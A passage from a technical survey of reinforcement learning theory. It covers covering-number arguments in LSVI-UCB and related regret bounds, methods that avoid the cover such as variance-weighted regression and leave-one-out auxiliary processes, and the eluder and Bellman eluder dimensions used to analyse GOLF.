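The tabular case shows how much the covering number depends on the way the proof describes the class. Let the 100 features be indicators for 10 states and 10 actions. A value function is then a table with 10 entries, and rounding each entry to a grid gives a log covering number of at most $10\log(10/\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ this is about 138, and the same uniform inequality gives $\beta \approx 780$. Jin and colleagues' log covering number is more than 2,000 times larger because their cover includes every possible bonus matrix, even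 though different matrices can give nearly the same table of values. Covering the tables directly becomes impractical when there are many more than $d^2$ states, which is the setting linear methods are meant for.

### Learning expectations without learning the transition law

The course slides describe LSVI-UCB as a method that learns a model. The agent estimates the transition law by

$$\hat P_h(\cdot \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_{\tau=1}^{k-1}\phi_\tau\,\delta_{s_{h+1}^\tau},$$

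where $\delta_{s'}$ puts a mass of 1 on the state $s'$, and then runs value iteration in this estimated model with the bonus added to the reward. The computation is the same as the regression on value targets, since averaging $V$ under $\hat P_h$ gives the ridge prediction for the target $V(s')$.

$\hat P_h$ can be useless as an estimate of the full transition law. If the next state is a real number with a continuous distribution, $\hat P_h$ puts all its mass on the observed next states, which have probability zero under the true distribution. For the function from the 100-state example, which is 1 on the observed states and 0 elsewhere, the estimated expectation is then off by about 1 however large the sample. Although the model is linear, each measure in $\mu_h$ can have infinitely many degrees of freedom, and Jin and colleagues note that no algorithm can establish closeness in total variation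 from a finite sample.

The regret proof only uses the expectations of functions in $\mathcal{V}$. Each of these functions has about $d + d^2$ parameters, too few to pick out an arbitrary set of observed states. If the guarantee had to cover all functions with values in $[0,H]$, the log covering number would grow with the number of states $S$, and $\beta$ would be of order $H\sqrt{S+d}$. With a million states and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound $S\log(H/\varepsilon)$ on the log covering number is about 9.2 million, compared with 373,000 for $\mathcal{V}$.

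The assumption of linear transitions can be weakened in the same way. The proof still works if $\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]$ is linear in the features for every $V \in \mathcal{V}$, even if the transition law as a whole is not. Jin and colleagues suggest that this relaxation could be useful when the features have enough structure to make $\mathcal{V}$ small.

### Segment rewards, games and concave utilities

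Several papers from 2026 extend the lemma to new problems, which requires showing that the value functions in each problem still belong to a class with a small cover.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, study agents that receive one signal for each of the $m$ segments in an episode, instead of a reward at every step. The signal is either the segment's total reward plus noise or a yes-or-no outcome whose probability depends on that total. A driving system, for example, might receive ratings of short clips. A bonus for uncertainty about the rewards of a whole segment depends on the history within the segment, so the agent cannot add it to a step-by-step Bellman update.

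The algorithm instead draws several random reward parameters around the current estimate and runs a version of LSVI-UCB with each. It then follows the policy with the highest estimated value at the initial state. The sampled reward changes the weights $w$ but not the form of the value function, so the bound on $\log N(\varepsilon)$ has the same formula as before. The inequality holds for all functions in the class at once, so it covers all the sampled rewards without a separate union bound.

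If sampled rewards can be as large as $R$, the range of the values grows to $[-HR, HR]$, the cover radius becomes $dHR/K$ and $\beta$ is of order $dHR$. For sum feedback, $R$ is of order $d$ when the ridge parameter and the largest true reward are constants. The part of the regret that comes from learning the transitions is then of order $d^{5/2}H^2\sqrt{K}$, compared with $d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt{K}$ for LSVI-UCB. At $d = 100$, the larger range multiplies this part of the regret by 100, while the cover multiplies it by 10. The number of segments has little effect on the regret with sum feedback, but the bound for binary feedback contains a factor that grows exponentially with segment length.

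In games, an algorithm can no longer simply take the maximum over actions. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) considers several players with different rewards. At every state, its algorithm computes an equilibrium from all the players' estimated values, applies risk operators that give more weight to bad outcomes, and uses the result as the next regression target.

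The cover for LSVI-UCB works because a small change in $Q$ causes only a small change in its maximum over actions. Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, are not stable in this way. In one of the paper's examples, two players receive 1 if both choose the first action, $\alpha$ if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. Standard selection rules pick the first action when $\alpha$ is just below 1 and the second when it is just above, so an arbitrarily small error in the estimated payoffs can change both players' actions. A nearby member of the cover could then lead to quite different play.

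Gonzales and colleagues use an equilibrium in which players favour better actions but do not always choose the best one. With strongly convex regularisation and risk penalties, the resulting policy changes by at most a constant times the change in $Q$. The constant multiplies the rounding error, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ can offset it at only a logarithmic cost. Their regret bound is

$$\tilde O\Big(L_{\text{env}}\,G\sqrt{Kd^3H^3}\Big) + KH\big(\varepsilon_{\text{env}} + L_{\text{env}}(\varepsilon_{\text{pol}}+\varepsilon_{\text{eq}})\big),$$

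where $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors, $G$ is the largest possible value and $L_{\text{env}}$ measures how strongly the risk operator for transitions responds to errors. The three $\varepsilon$ terms are the errors in computing the two kinds of risk and the equilibrium. The dependence on $d$ is the same as for LSVI-UCB, but the second part grows linearly with $K$ unless these computations become more accurate over time. Randomised play also increases the range of values. With entropy regularisation, $G = H(1+\log A/\kappa)$, where $A$ is the largest number of actions available to any player and $\kappa$ controls how closely players follow the best action. For $H = 10$, five actions and $\kappa = 1$, $G$ is about 26 instead of 10.

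*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* applies the method to objectives that are not a simple sum of rewards.

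## Ways to shrink or avoid the cover

The cover adds a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ to the regret of LSVI-UCB, and in the tabular case a cover of all functions on $S$ states adds a factor of $\sqrt{S}$. Both factors are avoidable. Most methods that remove them find a function that is close to the learned one but does not depend on the samples in question.

### Comparing with the optimal value function

UCRL2, an earlier tabular algorithm, has regret of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$. Its analysis bounds the sum of the absolute errors in the estimated transition probabilities. This sum equals $2/H$ times the largest error in the expectation of any function with values in $[0,H]$, so the bound is uniform over these functions and includes the extra $\sqrt{S}$.

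Azar and colleagues split the error instead. Write $PV$ for the expected value of $V$ at the next state and $\hat PV$ for its estimate from $n$ visits. Then

$$(\hat P - P)V_{h+1} = (\hat P - P)V^*_{h+1} + (\hat P - P)(V_{h+1} - V^*_{h+1}).$$

Hoeffding's inequality applies to the first term because $V^*_{h+1}$ is fixed. The agent can compute the resulting bonus without $V^*$, since the bonus depends only on $H$, $n$ and a logarithmic factor $L$.

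The second term still depends on the data. Let $\Delta = V_{h+1} - V^*_{h+1}$, which is never negative if the estimates are optimistic. Bernstein's inequality bounds the error in the probability of each next state $s'$ by a term of order $\sqrt{P(s')L/n}$ plus one of order $L/n$. Azar and colleagues then treat likely and unlikely next states separately. A shorter route to the same result is the inequality $ab \le a^2 + b^2/4$, which gives

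$$\sqrt{\frac{P(s')L}{n}}\,\Delta(s') \le \frac{P(s')\Delta(s')}{H} + \frac{HL\,\Delta(s')}{4n}.$$

Summed over next states, the first part is $1/H$ times the expected value of $\Delta$ at the next step. It inflates the error by a factor of $1 + 1/H$ per step, which stays below $e$ over a whole episode. The second part is at most $SH^2L/(4n)$. Because it falls as $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt{n}$, its sum over all visits grows only logarithmically with time. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is of order

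$$H\sqrt{SAT} + H^2S^2A.$$

The table gives the average loss per episode that the two bounds allow for $S = 10{,}000$, $A = 4$ and $H = 10$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The largest possible loss is 10.

| Episodes | Uniform bound, $HS\sqrt{AT}$ | Comparison with $V^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 10 | 10 |
| 400 billion | 1 | 0.11 |
| 40 trillion | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 4,000 trillion | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

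Both bounds stop being vacuous at about the same point. The second bound's advantage then grows towards $\sqrt{S} = 100$, so the comparison with $V^*$ speeds up late learning but does not shorten the initial phase. With the published constants and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is vacuous for the first $3 \times 10^{15}$ episodes. Azar and colleagues state that the leading term dominates once $T \ge HS^3A$, but comparing the two terms gives $HS^3A$ episodes, which is $H^2S^3A$ steps.

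Their second algorithm removes another $\sqrt{H}$ by basing the bonus on the empirical variance of the next value. For the value function of the policy the agent follows, the expected sum of the $H$ next-value variances in an episode equals the variance of the total reward, which is at most $H^2$. Bounding each variance separately by $H^2$ would give a total of $H^3$. The tighter $H^2$ bound leads to the optimal rate of $\sqrt{HSAT}$ for large $T$.

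Later work removed the long initial phase. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, report that algorithms that estimate a tabular model are optimal whether the data come from a simulator, exploration or a fixed dataset, even when data are very scarce. Standard Q-learning, which stores no model, is suboptimal in some regimes. It is not known whether any model-free method can be optimal in every regime and still use less memory than model-based algorithms.

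### Auxiliary processes that leave out one state's samples

With a simulator, a learner can draw $N$ next states for every state-action pair, estimate the transition probabilities and compute the optimal policy of the estimated process. This method is difficult to analyze because the estimated process's optimal value function $\hat V^*$ depends on every sample, including those from the pair $(s,a)$ at which the proof evaluates it. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2019) removes this dependence by changing the process at $s$.

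For a number $u$, an auxiliary process makes $s$ absorbing, so that the agent never leaves it, and sets the reward there to $(1-\gamma)u$. The discounted value of $s$ is then $u$. All other states keep their estimated transitions. The optimal value function $\hat V^*_{s,u}$ of this process does not depend on the samples drawn at $s$, so for a fixed $u$ Bernstein's inequality applies to its mean over those samples.

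If $u = \hat V^*(s)$, the auxiliary process has the same optimal value function as the original estimated process. The Bellman equations at the other states are unchanged, and $s$ has the right value by construction. This choice of $u$ depends on the samples at $s$, but it is a single number. Changing $u$ by some amount changes the value function by at most that amount everywhere, so a grid $U_s$ of candidate values gives

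$$\big|(\hat P - P)\hat V^*(s,a)\big| \le \max_{u \in U_s}\big|(\hat P - P)\hat V^*_{s,u}(s,a)\big| + 2\min_{u \in U_s}\big|\hat V^*(s) - u\big|.$$

A crude bound that uses only the fixed function $V^*$ first confines $\hat V^*(s)$ to an interval around $V^*(s)$. Agarwal and colleagues show that $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ evenly spaced points in this interval are enough. For $\gamma = 0.99$ that is 10,000 points, whose logarithm is 9.2. If each of 10,000 states could take any of 10,000 values, the logarithm of the number of combinations would be $10{,}000 \times 9.2 = 92{,}000$. The proof's union bound over state-action pairs adds only $\log(SA)$.

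The resulting number of samples per pair is of order

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)\delta}$$

for any $\varepsilon$ up to $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is about 1,000 samples per pair before constants and the logarithm. If there are 10,000 states, each pair has 10,000 transition probabilities, so the learner finds a good policy without enough data to estimate the transition law. An earlier proof based on uniform convergence gave the same rate only for $\varepsilon \le 1/\sqrt{(1-\gamma)S}$, about 0.03 in this example.

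The auxiliary processes are used only in the proof, which requires the samples at $s$ to be independent of those at other states. A simulator guarantees this independence, but it can fail when an agent explores, because what the agent observes at one state affects how often it visits the others.

*Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to smaller samples. The argument of Agarwal and colleagues requires at least about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ samples per pair, because the proof repeatedly substitutes an error term into itself and the term must shrink each time. Li and colleagues reduce the threshold to about $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this lowers it from 10,000 to 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Below the new threshold, no learner is guaranteed to beat a random guess.

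Their proof shows that the learned *policy*, rather than the value function, barely depends on the samples at any one pair. They make $s$ absorbing only if the agent takes the action $a$ there, and again place $u$ on a grid. But if two actions are nearly tied, even a tiny change in $u$ can change the optimal policy. Li and colleagues therefore add independent random amounts between 0 and $\xi$ to the estimated process's rewards before planning. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the best action in every state then leads the others by at least

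$$\omega = \frac{\xi\delta(1-\gamma)}{3SA^2},$$

and a grid with spacing $(1-\gamma)\omega/4$ contains a $u$ that gives exactly the learned policy.

The perturbation can be extremely small because the gap appears in the bound only through its logarithm. The proof uses $\xi = (1-\gamma)\varepsilon/(3S^5A^5)$. For $S = 10{,}000$, $A = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about $3 \times 10^{-25}$, and the grid has about $10^{35}$ points, a number whose natural logarithm is about 81. Double-precision arithmetic would round such a perturbation away, but the theorem also holds with exponents of 1 instead of 5, which makes $\xi$ about $10^{-6}$. Alternatively, the learner can leave the rewards unchanged, go through the actions in a fixed order, and choose the first one whose value is within a small random margin of the best.

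### Separate samples for each step

Splitting the data removes the dependence without any cover. Li and colleagues also analyse the finite-horizon case, in which the simulator draws $N$ next states for every state, action and step. Planning runs backward, so the estimate $\hat V_{h+1}$ uses only samples from later steps and is independent of those at step $h$. A union bound over the $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step is therefore enough, and the learner needs no random perturbation. The method uses on the order of $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ samples in total, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors when the transition law changes from step to step.

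If the transition law is the same at every step, using separate samples for each step multiplies the number of samples needed by $H$, because the learner can't pool samples across steps. A learner with a fixed dataset has to divide whole trajectories into $H$ groups, because the state at step $h+1$ affects everything later in the same trajectory.

Alternating between two halves of the data would not work. Suppose the regressions at steps 3 and 1 use the first half and the regression at step 2 uses the second. The target at step 1 contains $\hat Q_2$, which depends on $\hat Q_3$ and therefore also on the first half, so the target is not independent of the data used in the step 1 regression.

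For LSVI-UCB, the cover increases the number of episodes by a factor of $d$, so replacing that with a factor of $H$ would often require fewer episodes. But an exploring agent keeps revising its estimates, and after each revision of $V_{h+1}$ it would need new samples at step $h$, then at each earlier step in turn.

### Variance-weighted regression in linear models

The comparison with $V^*$ also works for linear processes, but the correction term is harder to bound because the tabular proof sums errors over next states, and a linear process may have infinitely many. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) still uses a cover for the remainder $V_k - V^*$, where $V_k$ is the optimistic value function in episode $k$. The remainder's small variance makes the cover's contribution to the bound negligible.

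Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB++, replaces ordinary ridge regression with a weighted version. At step $h$ it minimises

$$\lambda\|w\|^2 + \sum_{\tau=1}^{k-1}\frac{\big(w^\top\phi_\tau - V_{k,h+1}(s_{h+1}^\tau)\big)^2}{\bar\sigma_\tau^2},$$

where $\bar\sigma_\tau^2$ is a cautious estimate of the variance of the next value. After this weighting, the noise from $V^*$ has variance at most about 1, and a self-normalized inequality of Bernstein's type allows a bonus multiplier $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d}$. The sum of the bonuses is then of order

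$$\beta\sqrt{dH\sum_{k,h}\sigma_{k,h}^2},$$

apart from lower-order terms. As in the tabular case, the variances add up to about $H^2K$ instead of $H^3K$, so the leading term of the regret is $d\sqrt{H^3K}$.

#### Why the value function must decrease

The weight for an observation stays the same after the episode in which the agent made it, but later regressions apply new value functions to that observation. The weight must therefore bound the variance of the remainder for all of them. He and colleagues ensure this by never letting the optimistic estimate increase:

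$$Q_k(s,a) = \min\big\{\text{new estimate with bonus},\; Q_{k-1}(s,a),\; H\big\}.$$

The remainder then lies between 0 and its earlier value, and its variance is at most $H$ times its mean. Since $V^*$ is unknown, the algorithm also computes a pessimistic value function below $V^*$ and uses the gap between the two estimates as an upper bound on the remainder.

Azar and colleagues take the same minimum in the tabular algorithm, where the minimum of two tables is another table. For linear models, the minimum of $l$ estimates depends on $l$ sets of weights and bonus matrices. Covering it requires rounding each set separately, which multiplies the log covering number by $l$. If the agent updated its estimate in every episode, $l$ would grow to $K$ and the covering argument would fail.

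LSVI-UCB++ updates only when the determinant of the data matrix for at least one step has doubled since the last update. Until then, the old bonus is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times what the current data would give. There are $H$ matrices, each $d \times d$, so the number of updates is at most of order $dH\log(1+K/\lambda)$. With $d = 100$, $H = 10$ and the paper's $\lambda = 1/H^2$, this expression is about 18,000 for a million episodes and 25,000 for a billion.

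The log covering number is of order $d^2$ for a single estimate and therefore of order $d^3H$ for the minimum. He and colleagues choose the weights so that the weighted remainder has variance of at most about $1/(d^3H)$. This cancels the factor of $d^3H$ from the cover, so the cover no longer affects the leading term.

#### The regret bound and a corrected proof

The full regret bound is

$$\tilde O\big(d\sqrt{H^3K} + d^7H^8\big).$$

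The first term of the LSVI-UCB++ bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors and improves on LSVI-UCB by a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$. In the example, that factor is about 32, but the second term is $10^{22}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is vacuous for the first $10^{21}$ episodes and becomes smaller than the LSVI-UCB bound only after about $10^{34}$ episodes. The result settles the optimal rate for linear processes, but it gives no reason to expect LSVI-UCB++ to learn faster in any realistic number of episodes. Updating infrequently does help in practice, because the running time grows in proportion to $K$ rather than $K^2$.

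*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Hu, Chen and Huang, 2022) had already claimed the same leading term, using weighted regression and the split around $V^*$. It added a second, "over-optimistic" value function to get a decreasing upper bound on the remainder. He et al. found an error in the proof that this function decreases. One step wrongly infers an ordering of the expected optimistic values from an ordering of the over-optimistic ones. The variance estimates could therefore be too small for later episodes.

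In an erratum, Hu and colleagues accept the correction and adopt the infrequent updates of LSVI-UCB++. They credit He and colleagues and, independently, Agarwal, Jin and Zhang (2022) with first reaching the optimal rate for linear processes.

### Covering models instead of value functions

LSVI-UCB must relabel its old transitions whenever its value function changes, because the regression weights $w$ describe the expectation of one particular $V$. If the unknown parameters instead describe the transition law, the algorithm can keep its old targets. Ayoub, Jia and colleagues take this approach in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (2020).

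In a linear mixture process, the transition law is a weighted sum of $d$ known base models, $P_h = \theta_{h,1}P_1 + \dots + \theta_{h,d}P_d$, with unknown weights. Value-targeted regression chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{k-1}\Big(V_{\tau,h+1}(s_{h+1}^\tau) - \sum_{i=1}^d\theta_{h,i}\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_i(\cdot \mid s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)}\big[V_{\tau,h+1}(s')\big]\Big)^2,$$

usually with a ridge penalty. The target for episode $\tau$ uses the value function with which the agent began that episode. Because it was computed before the next state was drawn, the noise has mean zero given the past, and the inequality for a fixed function applies without a cover of the value functions.

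Hu and colleagues list the regret of this method as $\sqrt{d^2H^3T}$, the same order as the hypothetical fixed-$V$ version of LSVI-UCB. Variance weighting was also easier to introduce here. Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári did so in 2021 by estimating the variance of the optimistic value function directly. In linear processes, that estimate would need a cover.

For a general class of models, the bound depends instead on the log covering number of the model class, which can be larger than the class of value functions. An unrestricted table of transition probabilities has about $S^2A$ entries, or 400 million for 10,000 states and 4 actions, while a value function has 10,000. The learner must also compute the expected value of $V$ under each base model. As He and colleagues point out, this requires an integration or sampling procedure, which can take a lot of computation or even be intractable.

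### Prior mass near the truth

Thompson sampling draws a function or model from a posterior distribution and acts as if it were correct. Azar and colleagues describe it as a practical competitor to optimism, though the guarantees they cite for its basic form apply only to regret averaged over the prior. The standard version can explore too little in the worst case, so Zhang's *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a term to the posterior that favours functions predicting high rewards.

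The analysis replaces the union bound with a bound on the posterior's normalising constant. Let $p_0$ be the prior, $f^*$ the true function, $\mathcal{L}(f)$ the total squared loss on the data and $\eta$ a positive constant. For any set $\mathcal{B}$ of functions near $f^*$,

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{f \sim p_0}\Big[e^{-\eta(\mathcal{L}(f)-\mathcal{L}(f^*))}\Big] \le \log\frac{1}{p_0(\mathcal{B})} + \eta\max_{f \in \mathcal{B}}\big(\mathcal{L}(f)-\mathcal{L}(f^*)\big).$$

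This follows from discarding every function outside $\mathcal{B}$. If $\mathcal{B}$ contains the functions within $\varepsilon$ of $f^*$, the last term is a rounding error, and $\log(1/p_0(\mathcal{B}))$ replaces the log covering number. PAC-Bayes bounds similarly weight functions instead of counting them.

The new term is at most $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ for a uniform prior over a finite class $\mathcal{F}$. It is at most $\log N(\varepsilon)$ for a uniform prior over the smallest $\varepsilon$-cover, because at least one member of the cover lies in $\mathcal{B}$. The term can be much smaller if the prior favours functions in $\mathcal{B}$.

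For linear functions with 20 weights in the unit ball and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a uniform prior gives mass $0.01^{20}$ to a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ inside the unit ball, so the term is $20\log 100 \approx 92$. Half of the prior could instead go to functions with only two nonzero weights, spread evenly over the 190 possible pairs. If the true function has this form and is not too close to the boundary, the term is then at most $\log 2 + \log 190 + 2\log 100 \approx 15$. The learner does not need to know which two weights matter. If the true function has more nonzero weights and the other half of the prior is uniform, the term rises only from 92 to 93.

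Random sampling removes the penalty for using a cover only if the analysis uses the prior in this way. He et al. cite a Thompson-sampling algorithm for linear Markov decision processes with regret of order $\sqrt{d^4H^5K}$, which is $\sqrt{dH}$ times that of LSVI-UCB. Prior-mass methods also require sampling from the posterior, which may be computationally infeasible for a rich class. If the posterior is over value functions rather than models, the double-sampling problem returns, and the posterior needs a correction like the one in the minimax variant of fitted Q-iteration.

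## General function classes: covering numbers and the eluder dimension together

A small function class does not guarantee fast learning when the agent has to collect its own data. Suppose there is one state, each episode lasts one step, and the agent chooses among $A$ actions. One good action gives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2+\Delta$, and each of the others gives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2$. The reward is otherwise 0. The class $\mathcal{F}$ has one hypothesis per action, under which that action is the good one, so $\log|\mathcal{F}| = \log A$.

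For $A = 1{,}000$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, this logarithm is only 6.9. If the agent saw the rewards of all 1,000 actions in every trial, it could identify the good action with 95% confidence after about 2,100 trials, by Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound. But it sees only the reward of the action it chooses. Distinguishing a reward probability of 0.6 from 0.5 takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2 = 100$ trials, and the agent learns almost nothing about the other actions from trying one. It therefore needs on the order of $A/\Delta^2 = 100{,}000$ trials.

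The tabular lower bound, of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$, leads to the same conclusion. With one state and one step it is of order $\sqrt{AT}$, so no algorithm can guarantee an average loss below $\varepsilon$ before about $A/\varepsilon^2$ trials. Noise in the rewards is only part of the difficulty, because even if the good action always gave a reward of 1 and the others always gave 0, the agent would still need about 500 trials on average to find it.

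With a fixed dataset, the concentrability coefficient $C$ accounts for the missing factor. If the data cover all $A$ actions equally, then $C = A$, and the sample complexity $C\log|\mathcal{F}|/\varepsilon^2$ includes that factor. An exploring agent has no such dataset, so a bound on its regret needs a second measure, of how many different inputs the agent has to try.

### The eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, introduced such a measure for one-step problems. An input $z$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of earlier inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ if two functions $f, f' \in \mathcal{F}$ satisfy

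$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-f'(x_i)\big)^2} \le \varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad |f(z)-f'(z)| > \varepsilon.$$

Data from the earlier inputs then cannot determine the value at $z$. The eluder dimension $\dim_E(\mathcal{F},\varepsilon)$ is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is $\varepsilon'$-independent of its predecessors, for a single $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$. It generalizes the dimension of a vector space, which is the length of the longest sequence of vectors in which each is linearly independent of those before it.

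An input is never independent of a sequence that contains it, so the dimension is at most the number of inputs, which is $SA$ for a table of state-action values. In the example with one good action, the dimension is $A-1$ for any $\varepsilon < \Delta$. The hypotheses for actions $i$ and $j$ differ only at $i$ and $j$, so each of the first $A-1$ distinct actions the agent tries is independent of the ones before it. The last action is not independent, because any two hypotheses that differ there also differ at an action the agent has already tried.

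For linear functions $\langle w,\phi(x)\rangle$ with $d$ features, and with weights and features of length at most 1, a determinant argument like the one for LSVI-UCB bounds the dimension. The difference $v$ between two weight vectors has length at most 2. Let $V_t$ be the sum of $\phi_i\phi_i^\top$ over the first $t-1$ inputs plus $\varepsilon^2/4$ times the identity matrix. If $v$ shows that input $t$ is independent, then $v^\top V_t v \le 2\varepsilon^2$ and $|v^\top\phi_t| > \varepsilon$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, $\phi_t^\top V_t^{-1}\phi_t > 1/2$, so each new input multiplies the determinant by more than 3/2. Since the determinant after $n$ inputs is at most $(\varepsilon^2/4 + n/d)^d$,

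$$\Big(\frac{3}{2}\Big)^n \le \Big(1+\frac{4n}{d\varepsilon^2}\Big)^d,$$

which makes $n$ at most of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For $d = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the inequality allows at most about 700 inputs. An explicit formula in *A Free Lunch from the Noise* (2021) gives about 1,100.

The table compares the two measures of size, omitting constants. The row for quadratic functions uses a result from *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014).

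| Class | Log covering number | Eluder dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Any value in $[0,1]$ at a single input | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 1 |
| One good action among $A$ | $\log A$ | $A-1$ |
| Table with $SA$ entries | $SA\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $SA$ |
| Linear, $d$ features | $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Quadratic, $d$ features | $d^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $d^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |

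For linear functions the two measures are of the same order, but for other classes they can differ greatly. Threshold functions on $[0,1]$ have VC dimension 1 but infinite eluder dimension, because along a decreasing sequence of inputs, two thresholds can always agree on the earlier inputs and disagree on the next. Foster and Rakhlin point out that the eluder dimension is exponential even for a single ReLU neuron.

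### The Bellman eluder dimension

With more than one step, the agent's loss depends on the Bellman errors $f_h - \mathcal{T}_h f_{h+1}$, averaged over the states and actions its policy reaches. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, adapt the definition in two ways. They replace inputs with distributions over state-action pairs, and differences between two functions with Bellman errors. A distribution $\nu$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ if some Bellman error $g$ satisfies

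$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_i}[g]\big)^2} \le \varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad \big|\mathbb{E}_\nu[g]\big| > \varepsilon.$$

The Bellman eluder dimension $d_{\text{BE}}$ is the length of the longest such sequence, maximized over steps $h$. The distributions are either those that greedy policies of functions in $\mathcal{F}$ produce or point masses on single state-action pairs, whichever family gives the smaller dimension.

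Under Bellman completeness, $d_{\text{BE}}$ is at most the eluder dimension, because $\mathcal{T}_h f_{h+1}$ is in the class and the Bellman error is then a difference between two members. It is also at most of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for problems with Bellman rank $d$, an earlier measure. The Bellman rank is $d$ if the average Bellman error of $f$ under the policy of $f'$ is an inner product of two $d$-dimensional vectors, one depending only on $f$ and the other only on $f'$.

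The new dimension $d_{\text{BE}}$ can be much smaller than both the eluder dimension and the Bellman rank. One of the paper's constructions has $m$ actions, a single step and no rewards. Function $f_i$ assigns the value 2 to action $i$ and 1 to all others. The eluder dimension is at least $m-1$ and the Bellman rank is $m$, but $d_{\text{BE}}$ is at most 5. The eluder dimension counts the many places where these functions disagree with one another, but every function is wrong by at least 1 at every action, so a few trials of any action rule them all out. In the problem with one good action, by contrast, each wrong hypothesis is wrong at only two actions, and $d_{\text{BE}}$ is $A-1$.

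### GOLF: optimism over a confidence set

Jin and colleagues use this dimension to analyse the algorithm GOLF (Global Optimism based on Local Fitting). They scale rewards so that the total per episode is at most 1, which makes a regret bound of $K$ vacuous. As in the minimax variant of fitted Q-iteration, the learner has a second class $\mathcal{G}$ that contains $\mathcal{T}_h f_{h+1}$ for every $f \in \mathcal{F}$.

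For each step $h$, let $L_h(g,f_{h+1})$ be the sum of squared differences between $g(s,a)$ and the target $r + \max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s',a')$ over all past transitions. Before each episode, GOLF forms the confidence set

$$\mathcal{B} = \Big\{f \in \mathcal{F}:\; L_h(f_h,f_{h+1}) \le \min_{g\in\mathcal{G}_h}L_h(g,f_{h+1}) + \beta \;\text{ for every } h\Big\}.$$

It then picks the member of $\mathcal{B}$ with the highest value at the initial state, follows its greedy policy for one episode and adds the new transitions to the data. The pessimistic algorithm of Xie and colleagues builds a similar set for each policy but scores the policy by the lowest value in that set.

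#### Confidence sets of width log N

The width $\beta$ comes from a covering argument. The difference between $L_h(f_h,f_{h+1})$ and $L_h(\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1},f_{h+1})$ is a sum of excess losses like those in fitted Q-iteration. Freedman's inequality and a union bound over a cover of radius $1/K$, the steps and the episodes therefore give the fast rate for squared loss. Jin and colleagues set

$$\beta = c\log\big(N(1/K)\,KH/\delta\big),$$

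where $N$ is the covering number of $\mathcal{F}\cup\mathcal{G}$ and $c$ is a constant. They define the cover for all $H$ steps jointly, but each regression involves only two consecutive steps. Covers for those steps are enough, so the logarithm need not grow with $H$.

With high probability, $Q^*$ is then always in $\mathcal{B}$. Also, the function $f^k$ that GOLF picks in episode $k$ satisfies, at every step $h$,

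$$\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\big[f_h^k-\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1}^k\big]\Big)^2 \le O(\beta).$$

The right-hand side does not grow with the number of episodes, so whatever function the agent picks, its squared errors on all earlier policies sum to at most order $\log N$.

#### The pigeonhole lemma

Because $Q^*$ is in $\mathcal{B}$, GOLF's estimate at the initial state is optimistic, so the regret of episode $k$ is at most this estimate minus the true value of $\pi_k$. That difference equals the sum over steps of the expected Bellman errors of $f^k$ under $\pi_k$. The budget limits the errors of $f^k$ under earlier policies, but the regret depends on its errors under $\pi_k$.

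The dimension connects the two. Fix a step and an $\varepsilon$, and count the episodes in which the new error exceeds $\varepsilon$. Write $B$ for the budget, which is a constant times $\beta$, and take a number of bins $L$ just above $B/\varepsilon^2$. Go through these episodes in order, putting the distribution of each new policy into a bin whose contents it is independent of. If there were no such bin, the new error would exceed $\varepsilon$ at a distribution that depends on all $L$ bins. The squared errors of $f^k$ would then sum to more than $\varepsilon^2$ in every bin, and to more than $L\varepsilon^2 > B$ in total, which the budget rules out. So every distribution finds a bin, and no bin can hold more than $d_{\text{BE}}$ of them. The number of episodes with an error above $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most

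$$\Big(\frac{B}{\varepsilon^2}+1\Big)d_{\text{BE}}.$$

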